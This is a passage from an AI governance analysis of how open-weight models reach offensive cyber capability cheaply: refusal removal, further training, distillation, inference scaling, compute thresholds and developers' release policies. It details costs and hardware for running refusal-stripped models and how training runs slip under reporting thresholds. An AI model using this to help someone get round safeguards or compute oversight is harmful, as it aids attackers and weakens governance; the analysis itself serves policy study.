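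For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 71% on GPQA and 53 on the index.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Small models probably also do better on short test questions than on long tasks such as building an attack, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't measure. Otherwise, a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars would put its owner at most about half a year ahead of someone with a gaming card, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which needs a server, to be about level overall with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

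A patient user can also run the full-size model at home. A commenter in TechTechTech's online discussion *GLM-5.2* described running a 4-bit version of that model on a machine with 512 GB of ordinary memory and two old gaming cards. The machine produced about 6 tokens a second and cost $2,400 to build, before hardware prices rose. The claim is anonymous, but the bandwidth formula supports it. Memory of that kind, in a server processor with the usual eight channels, can supply about 154 GB per second. At 4 bits, the model reads 20 GB of weights for each token, so the limit is 7.7 tokens a second. The same calculation gives a limit of about 28 tokens a second for the machine with two L40S cards, and its owner measured 18.

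Zhipu assumed 115 tokens a second when it timed the model's two-hour ExploitGym runs, according to *GLM-5.3*. Two hours at that speed is 828,000 tokens, which would take the home machine 38 hours to generate. It would also have to read its input, which can take even longer than generating the output. On the machine with the L40S cards, the cache that normally avoids rereading wasn't available, so an agent had to reread its whole history at every turn, which took about 70 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

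Home hardware is therefore a poor choice for someone who needs to make hundreds of attempts or respond quickly to a defender, but it is good enough for someone who needs a few long answers and can wait a day or two.

### Paying for access instead

Most people who use these models don't own hardware that can run them. Dozens of companies run open-weight models on their own servers and charge by the token. GMI Cloud counted ten outside firms offering GLM-5.1, the model before GLM-5.2, the cheapest of which charged an average of $0.74 per million tokens. Vultr, a general cloud company, documents both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash for its customers. Featherless' *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

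At these prices, a user spends a few dollars on work that would otherwise require a server. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic found Flash could build a chain of attacks on known software flaws for $20.40 in tokens.

Running a private server is cheaper only for heavy users. Spheron estimated in August that a private server would beat Zhipu's price of $4.40 per million output tokens at about 3.36 billion output tokens a month. That is nearly 1,300 tokens a second without a break, almost as much as Lambda got from its newer server. Spheron left out Zhipu's charge for input tokens, and including it would lower the break-even point considerably for agents. Ayoub and colleagues estimate a much lower cost for self-hosting, at $1.92 to $3.55 per million output tokens and under ten cents per million input tokens. They assume full use around the clock and count only the cost of the chips, and their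 employers sell software for self-hosting.

An attacker's main reason to pay more for a private server is to run a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But some companies also host models with their refusals removed, as Vonk found with GLM-5.3, so a customer can buy those answers by the token without handling the weights. Such a host has already decided not to filter its model's output and has little commercial reason to look closely at its customers, but it does hold their payment details and can see their requests. A cloud company that rents out a bare server normally sees only that a customer is paying for eight chips and using them.

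## Can more computing at run time replace a larger training run?

Someone running a model can replace some training with inference scaling, which means using more compute on each answer. On many tests, a model can match one trained with ten times as much compute if it uses roughly 10 to 100 times as much on each answer. There is much less evidence that inference scaling can replace larger amounts of training, and it works better for hacking than for problems whose answers are hard to check.

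### How extra compute improves an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Developers now train models, called reasoning models, to do this at length. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, classify this as sequential scaling, in which the model uses its compute on one line of work. In parallel scaling, the model makes many independent attempts at the same problem.

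If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But the user also has to know which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and someone attacking software can try each attack to see whether it works. Most questions have no such test, so users usually take the most common answer instead.

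Choosing the most common answer by vote can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A reliable checker would find a right answer among ten attempts 97% of the time, but with a vote, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports that the performance of voting levelled off or fluctuated in several settings as the number of answers grew. A method that tries to disprove the individual claims in each answer improved more steadily, but it helped little where the most common answer was already reliable.

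Search programs extend several partial solutions, estimate which look most promising and use the remaining compute on those. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives its rating as 3,055, about professional level, when the network picked moves directly, and 5,185 when it searched ahead. Search suits games well because the rules determine who has won.

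Agents can combine these methods. An agent is a model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has agents write tasks for another model, and a draft does badly if it is too easy or too hard for that model. Kimi K3 scored 0.18 with 45 minutes per task and 0.54 with three hours. The longer limit gave it time to test its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't have got right by reasoning alone.

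### How much training does it replace?

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) compares several ways of using more compute at run time to make up for less in training, or the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that developers could cut training compute tenfold on most language tasks by using 10 to 100 times as much compute at run time. The saving was much larger in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts with little compute. In the board game Hex, about 40 times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training when programs played weakly, but this stopped working as they approached perfect play.

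These estimates are out of date because they were made when GPT-4 was new and developers hadn't yet trained models to reason at length. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell models that used little inference, because that is cheaper with millions of customers. This would have left a lot of untapped capability for anyone willing to pay for more inference. Companies now use some of that capability, because the models they sell reason for a long time before answering.

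Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its reasoning counterpart. The estimate comes from a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across other tests and pairs of models, this multiple, which Epoch AI calls the compute-equivalent gain, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of ten. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

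Only about half of this tenfold gain came from thinking longer, and the rest came from reasoning training, according to Epoch AI's comparison of an Anthropic model with and without its extended thinking mode. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If the two effects multiply, each accounts for a roughly threefold gain. So the owner of an older model without reasoning training can't get the whole tenfold gain by running it longer. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which reasoning model came from which ordinary one.

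*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on public test results for models trained with different amounts of compute. Ruiloba Portilla is a fellow of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The paper estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The two token counts differ by only a factor of 14, but both ratios are within the 2023 range.

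| Estimate | Training compute replaced | Inference per task |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | about 10 times | 10–100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks that divide into steps | about 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers that are cheap to check | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1,000,000 times |
| Epoch AI, longer thinking alone | about 3 times | 10–20 times |
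| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA | about 10 times | 14–25 times |

For the same inference compute, a larger model that answers briefly can do better than a smaller one that reasons at length. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) compared small models trained to answer directly with small models trained to reason first, using the same teacher and the same questions. On open-ended maths, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters slightly beat a direct one with 14 billion. But the reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as much text as direct models of the same size. At equal inference compute, the direct models usually matched or beat them, and reasoning justified its extra compute only on open-ended questions and in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Reasoning was also 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, because the smaller models often spent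 the extra tokens on unproductive lines of reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that more run-time compute can replace a larger training run, though supporters of that idea often cite it. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold, and still matched o1's reported results. But o1 also reasons at length, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. R1 does show that a fairly small training run can produce a good reasoning model, which may be mostly due to DeepSeek's training methods.

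### Hacking agents with larger budgets

The most relevant tests of dangerous ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described what happened when it raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks fell only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate increased by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so

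success rate ≈ a + b × log(tokens)

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. If going from 5 million to 50 million tokens adds ten percentage points, the next ten points would take 500 million. The returns diminish steeply, but the early steps are cheap. At the 50 million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI has put the longest task in the set at 12 hours. No model completed a network attack simulation that would take an expert about 20 hours on a budget below 30 million tokens.

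AISI also found that the longer a task would take a person, the more compute an agent needs to do it. Its examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise faster than its fitted curve, in which a task 40 times as long needs at most 40 times the tokens. On either estimate, a small token budget cuts off long tasks first, so a tester with a tight limit can easily underestimate a model.

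More advanced models tend to gain more from a large inference budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, mostly for AISI. With a large budget, newer models solved harder problems and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the rest as the budget grew. This suggests that good training and heavy inference work best together, which limits how far one can replace the other.

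That study tested only closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but results for open-weight models are similar. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), where agents draw the physical layout of analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra had an average score of 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 using 34.5 million. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), small Qwen and Gemma models solved many more programming and system administration tasks as their budgets grew, then levelled off below the stronger models.

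Zhipu's ExploitGym results allow a similar comparison between longer run time and further training. Tripling GLM-5.2's time limit raised its total by about a third, while the post-training that produced GLM-5.3 more than tripled the total. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would have needed far more than three times the compute to match GLM-5.3, if that were possible at all.

### One long attempt or many short ones?

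An agent could use a large budget in one long session, learning as it goes, or start afresh several times and keep the best result. To compare the two, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *When Agents Slow Down* how much simple repetition adds to an agent's rating on the Elo scale, which is used in chess.

Suppose one group contains n attempts and another contains m, all by the same system. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so

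chance that the best attempt is in the first group = n ÷ (n + m)

If two identical agents make n and m independent attempts at a task and each keeps its best result, the odds that the first agent wins are n to m. Odds of ten to one equal 400 points on the Elo scale, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that learns usefully from its earlier attempts should gain more than that.

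Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens each on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as making a program run faster. The agents kept improving throughout. Several beat the 400-point rate at first, but when the researchers pooled the problems, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. They would have done better by starting over. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. The best human contestants on similar problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

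Independent attempts at a problem don't need to exchange data, so one operator can run them on separate machines or in different countries. The chips in a training run have to exchange data frequently, which is one reason a training run is easier to find.

### How many tasks before training is cheaper?

A developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. Choosing less training and more inference therefore saves compute only up to a certain number of tasks:

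N = training FLOP saved ÷ extra inference FLOP per task

Suppose the developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, which saves 9 × 10^24, and makes up the difference with 100 times the inference. This is the expensive end of the 2023 range for ordinary language tasks. If a task normally takes 10,000 tokens and the model has 40 billion active parameters, the sums are

normal inference = 2 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^4 = 8 × 10^14 FLOP

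extra inference = 99 × (8 × 10^14) ≈ 7.9 × 10^16 FLOP

N = (9 × 10^24) ÷ (7.9 × 10^16) ≈ 1.1 × 10^8

or about 110 million tasks. Agents use many more tokens, which brings the number down.

| Tokens per task, normally | Tokens at 100 times the inference | H100 GPU-hours per task at 50% utilisation | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.045 | 110 million |
| 1 million | 100 million | 4.5 | 1.1 million |
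| 100 million | 10 billion | 450 | 11,000 |

The last row is for a very long agent task that takes 100 million tokens before inference is multiplied. If 100 million is the total after multiplying, the middle row applies.

Counting FLOP understates the cost of inference. At the $1.92 to $3.55 per million output tokens that Ayoub and colleagues estimated for self-hosting, the first row breaks even in dollars after roughly three to five million tasks. A better exchange rate raises the break-even number. At Ruiloba Portilla's 25 times the inference, the same saving would last for about 470 million short tasks. The formula also assumes that both models have the same number of active parameters, but a model trained with less compute would usually be smaller and cheaper to run, which raises the break-even number further.

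Even with these corrections, people who need few outputs gain most. The industry now handles billions of queries a day, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. A service with one billion short requests a day would pass 110 million in under three hours, so its owner should train the better model. Someone who wants an agent to make 100 serious attempts at a problem, at 100 million tokens each, needs 450 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $900 and saves $10 million in training compute. They can also avoid paying for the smaller training run by starting from a published model.

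For the same reason, most customers probably don't use the most capable version of a model. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted that companies would sell the economical version widely and reserve heavier run-time computing for themselves or a few customers. Someone who controls the weights can choose their own run-time settings.

### Ord's argument

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes inference done when people use a finished model from inference done during a developer's training process. The two have quite different consequences.

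A new ability spreads more slowly when using it takes a lot of inference compute. If a model needs 100 times the compute per task, the chips its developer owns when it is ready can do only 1% as many tasks. The first systems able to do a person's job might cost more to run than employing the person. The weights would also be worth less to a thief who wanted to run the model at scale, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference.

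The exception is someone who wants a few very good results. Ord's example is a person seeking information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. If run-time compute can raise a model's performance, more existing models become good enough for that person. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. A law that counts only training compute would miss the smaller model. People can also spread inference across many data centres, which would make it harder for governments to follow AI progress by watching the largest ones.

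Ord points out that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can pass, and that getting beyond it takes substantial research. He doesn't want governments to abandon compute thresholds, partly because the most capable models will probably still be those that also had the most training.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord's argument that heavy inference will remain an economic burden. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a method that is too expensive this year may be affordable in a year or two. This weakens the limit on large-scale use that Ord describes, and it also helps someone who wants only a few results.

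When a developer uses the extra inference during training, the gain can end up in the weights. AlphaGo Zero used search to play better than its network could alone, then trained the network to imitate the stronger play. Repeating this over 29 million games brought an untrained network to professional level at Go, even without search. A language model developer could similarly run a model for a long time on hard problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next version to produce them directly. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

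If it worked well, a company could improve its models quickly without a much larger pretraining run and without outsiders noticing. Ord was unsure that it would work for language models, and in October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had done it successfully. Unlike heavy use of a finished model, it also wouldn't keep training compute low, because the inference counts toward the total, which Ord expects to pass the EU's threshold.

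### The reply from MIRI's fellow

Ruiloba Portilla wrote his analysis to test Ord's argument against a treaty, proposed by MIRI's governance team, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. His views are not necessarily MIRI's. He concludes that inference scaling weakens such limits without breaking them.

He found that in every half-year period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, although that number generally grew from one period to the next. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at every inference budget. In a comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger, which took nine times as much compute to train, scored higher on every test. It also gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per extra token on a test that simulates customer service.

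Ruiloba Portilla found that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference. This is very close to Ord's example, which swaps four orders of magnitude of inference for three of training, or 1.3 for one. They disagree about how far the trade can go. The GPQA comparison covers a tenfold difference in training, while Ord's example covers a thousandfold difference. In the 2023 estimates, a thousandfold saving in training was possible only where answers are easy to check, and even there it required far more than 10,000 times the inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also says the trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

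On most tasks, then, Ord's thousandfold example looks too optimistic. But Ruiloba Portilla studied single runs of each test and acknowledges that he didn't measure repeated attempts with a checker. That method should worry a regulator most, and it has the widest span in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates. His four main tests contain no hacking tasks, and his data are sparse. Models trained with more compute may also have had better training methods, which would make compute look more important than it is.

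He takes Ord's worry about inference inside training more seriously. Developers increasingly train small models, which are cheap to run, on a great deal of data, and he estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls about 73-fold a year. Good reasoning examples for training are therefore becoming very cheap to produce. Public data can't show whether any developer has turned this into a loop, so his evidence is only about the conditions for one.

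### Where extra thinking doesn't help

Epoch AI found that reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary models on about 10% of the tests it tracks, including GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. This figure probably understates how often extra thinking is useless in everyday tasks, because most common tests have answers that a computer can mark.

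McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria, from 16,000 to 10 million, and scores rose by 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of much harder general questions, letting the models submit repeatedly raised scores by 25 percentage points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by nine when they didn't.

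Even the nine points are generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, while a real user would have to pick out the correct one. When they counted only the first or last submission, results fell on most tests, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An expert who can recognise the best of ten answers will therefore get more from extra compute than a beginner who can't.

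This matters for Ord's example because slow laboratory tests limit repeated attempts in biology, just as they limit reinforcement learning. A hacking agent can test an attack on its own copy of the software any number of times, but attacks on a live network are harder to repeat because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Extra attempts also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, it stays zero however many attempts the model makes. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific facts from their tenfold estimate for this reason. An agent with internet access can look up some facts, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered well when given the right scientific abstract. The hard limit applies to facts the agent can't find and to skills too weak for the model to succeed even once.

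## Do the low-compute routes depend on someone else's pretraining run?

All four low-compute routes start from a model that somebody has already pretrained. The evidence suggests, however, that this pretraining doesn't set a firm limit on what the routes can achieve, and controlling future training runs does nothing about weights that are already public. Governing large runs would therefore only partly govern these routes.

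### What each route needs

| Route | What it needs from a source model | Can the source model's owner cut off access? | Can the result beat the source model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-training removal | weights | not once the weights are public | no |
| Further training | weights, or a host that will train the model for a customer | only if the model is hosted | yes |
| Distillation | outputs, plus a pretrained student | yes, but not to outputs already collected | on some tasks |
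| Inference scaling | weights or paid access | only to paid access | yes, up to a plateau |

Distillation depends on two pretraining runs, one for the teacher model and one for the student. A developer who can't pretrain the student has to download a model that is already pretrained.

Anyone could avoid depending on others by pretraining a model of their own, and a small one is cheap. The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens, so each took about

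6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

or 13,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost about $26,000 at $2 an hour. Those models weren't competitive even with others of their size. People rely on someone else's pretraining because it gives them a far better model than they could afford to make.

### Beating the source model

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a model that can do more than the models that went into it, which should not happen if the low-compute routes only spread existing ability. It has the same base as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high at building attacks.

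Lebovic found other possible exceptions among distilled models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, allegedly a distilled copy of Claude Opus 4.6, regularly beat Opus 4.6 on his security tests. A Qwen model with only 35 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop when quantised, also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. Small Qwen models of the previous generation couldn't complete the tests at all. These results come from the same ten scenarios as his GLM-5.1 comparison, so they are just as tentative.

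A student can beat its teacher partly because its developer selects what it learns from. Suppose the teacher solves a certain type of problem in 20% of attempts. If the developer collects ten attempts at each problem and keeps only those that pass a check, the chance of having at least one correct solution to a given problem is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The student then trains on correct solutions to most of the problems, even though most of the teacher's attempts fail, so it could become more reliable than the teacher. For problems the teacher never solves, the student needs reinforcement learning or some other source of examples.

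If the distillation allegation is wrong, Alibaba matched Opus 4.6 without copying it. The case would then show that a company with its own pretrained models can catch up by other means, but it would not be evidence about distillation.

Zhipu and Alibaba, the companies behind these exceptions, both pretrain large models themselves. There is no comparable public example from a small group. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and the resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's own o3. So developers can go well beyond a source model, but nobody has shown that they can do it with little compute.

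### How soon do good source models arrive?

Needing someone else's model is a weak constraint if a good one is soon free to download. Researchers usually measure this delay by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with that of the earliest closed model that performs about as well.

UK AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. CAISI combines results from several public and private tests into one scale.

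| Measured by | Type of ability | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
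| CAISI | overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on hacking has narrowed. Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at about 4 months on its general index. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months on hacking, which used a different mix of tests, is the main reason to doubt the shorter figures.

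The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. GPQA is now too easy to separate the best models, and developers may have trained on similar questions. Private tests tend to show a wider gap, as Ihle found for Chinese models.

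AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The models it tested were all released by June 2026, and it warned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

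Other good source models arrived in the meantime. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's newest model on a simulated company network with 32 steps between the first foothold and full success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are good evidence only about small, poorly protected systems.

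For an attacker, the effective gap may be shorter than any of these figures. CAISI tested the American models with their outside safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. GLM-5.2 never refused to help build attacks in the ten tasks where CAISI checked. Someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards gains nothing from that model's four-month lead.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run, which helps with inference scaling. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, so the same money pays for about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

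### Would governance catch the runs that produce them?

GLM-5's pretraining fell about a third short of the EU's compute threshold, and much further short of the one in US state laws.

The cluster needn't have attracted attention either. About 1,800 H100s could have done the job in 90 days. Their combined peak speed is

1,800 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second

The revoked US executive order asked owners to report only clusters more than fifty times as fast as this one. At Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100s, its chips would draw a little over 2 megawatts before cooling, compared with over 100 for the largest data centres. Zhipu may have used a larger cluster for a shorter time, but the run was not large enough to require one.

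The compute needed for a given ability is also falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continues,

compute needed after t months = compute needed now × 2^(−t ÷ 8)

and a model as good as GLM-5 would take 10^24 FLOP after about 22 months. That is the level at which MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs. About 260 H100s could do it in 90 days. Using the ends of Epoch AI's range, the time would be between 14 and 38 months.

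This is a rough projection. Epoch AI used data from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they hack. Part of the more recent improvement comes from training on stronger models' outputs, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly if leading developers stopped producing stronger models.

Besides setting thresholds, governments can affect a run by limiting access to the chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays reports by Reuters and The Information, all based on insiders, that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The reports also suggest that new American restrictions on renting such chips are slowing Chinese developers. Zhipu had postponed the release of GLM-5.5 from November 2026 to the end of the year, and the restrictions could push it into 2027. The time between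 Moonshot's top models could grow from six months to twelve or more, in which case Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027.

If these reports are right, the supply of good source models depends on hardware that governments can still control. But the evidence is only a forecast so far. American companies also tightened their defences against distillation around the same time, so a delay to GLM-5.5 wouldn't show which measure caused it.

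The new rule also leaves room for a smaller run. According to Cornelißen, it requires a licence for supplying American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese customers more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Pretraining GLM-5 on that many chips would take about seven months, which is slow but possible.

### Why publication matters more than the next run

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to block users or withdraw the model, as AISI points out. Stopping the company's next training run wouldn't restore that power.

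Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate.

Governments have little time to act between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Anyone could therefore keep a copy of the model four days after the assessment, when governments had only just begun to test it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model.

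Weights can also be stolen, which no release policy prevents. But most people today use source models that developers chose to publish, so developers' own release policies matter a great deal.

### How developers decide what to publish

Developers of open-weight models have only recently begun to hold back releases for safety reasons. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, cites a SemiAnalysis count from October 2026 of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of them.

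Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to give safety as the reason for a delay, according to Inc. Russia. It planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for up to two weeks while it tried to make the model less useful for attacks without weakening it for defence. It also offered free security audits, which could help defenders, and reserved the most sensitive attack functions for verified users. That restriction works only on Zhipu's own service, not on downloaded copies. In practice, the delay gave defenders up to two extra weeks.

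In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, the American company behind the Inkling models, proposes widening access in stages. The stages include monitored access to a hosted model, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. The company would move to a more open stage only when evidence supported it, and a model it held back could become safe enough to publish as defences improved. Staged access has an advantage over a fixed delay because the company can reverse each step until it releases the weights.

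Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test the model, and also fine-tuned it to look for the worst that someone else could make it do. The company concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But Inkling isn't among the most capable models, so the company hasn't yet had to decide whether to hold back a model that would have sold well as an open release.

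DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the most specific. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes a 12-page document covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek places each model in one of three levels for each risk:

| Level | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
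| L1 | weaker than the strongest open-weight model | routine assessment |
| L2 | at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | analysis against "red lines", testing without guardrails, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the frontier | no release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin |

At L2, DeepSeek also says it will consider a staged release and give priority to protections that still work after the weights are public. It assesses the weights separately from its online service, without the service's filters. Even without the filters, a model could do well in these tests because it refuses requests, and an attacker could then remove the refusals.

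The levels are also relative to what other companies have published, so the least cautious developer can weaken everyone else's rules. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 55. The new model is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company publishes a model that scores 60 the following week, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and DeepSeek can release it after a routine assessment even though it is as dangerous as before.

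Even L3 leaves the decision to DeepSeek, which appoints the committee and keeps the record of the safety margin. The policy may not be final, because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). If DeepSeek keeps to the policy, it will be a notable change of direction for a company that Transformer criticised a year earlier for neglecting safety testing on its V3.2 model.

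观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. If they succeed, people who download the weights will get a less dangerous model, which is a bigger benefit than a short delay. But hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill, and somebody could train it back in.

### What if frontier pretraining stopped?

If all developers stopped pretraining models larger than today's, but published weights and paid access to existing closed models remained available, the four routes would level off at different points.

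Safety-training removal would immediately stop improving and stay at the level of the best published model. For hacking, that would currently be GLM-5.3 or something close to it.

Distillation would probably keep helping weaker developers for longer. The teacher models they learn from are still improving, but would stop, so the gap of roughly four to seven months should shrink. A small student model might never hold as much knowledge as a large teacher, though, and companies could slow the catch-up by restricting access to their models.

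Inference scaling, or using more compute at run time, would further improve performance on each task. If it helped as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a model pretrained with GLM-5's 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with about 7 × 10^25. A tenfold gain is optimistic for most tasks, because GLM models already reason at length and so already get some of this gain. The gain could be larger where answers are easy to check, but it would still reach a limit.

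The gains from further training are much harder to predict. Two months of it improved GLM-5.2's base model a lot, and nobody knows how much more the same base could gain. Developers could also put the compute they saved on pretraining into reinforcement learning. A ban that counted only pretraining would then shift the large runs to a later stage, and a ban on all large runs would have to count the compute used to generate practice attempts during reinforcement learning.

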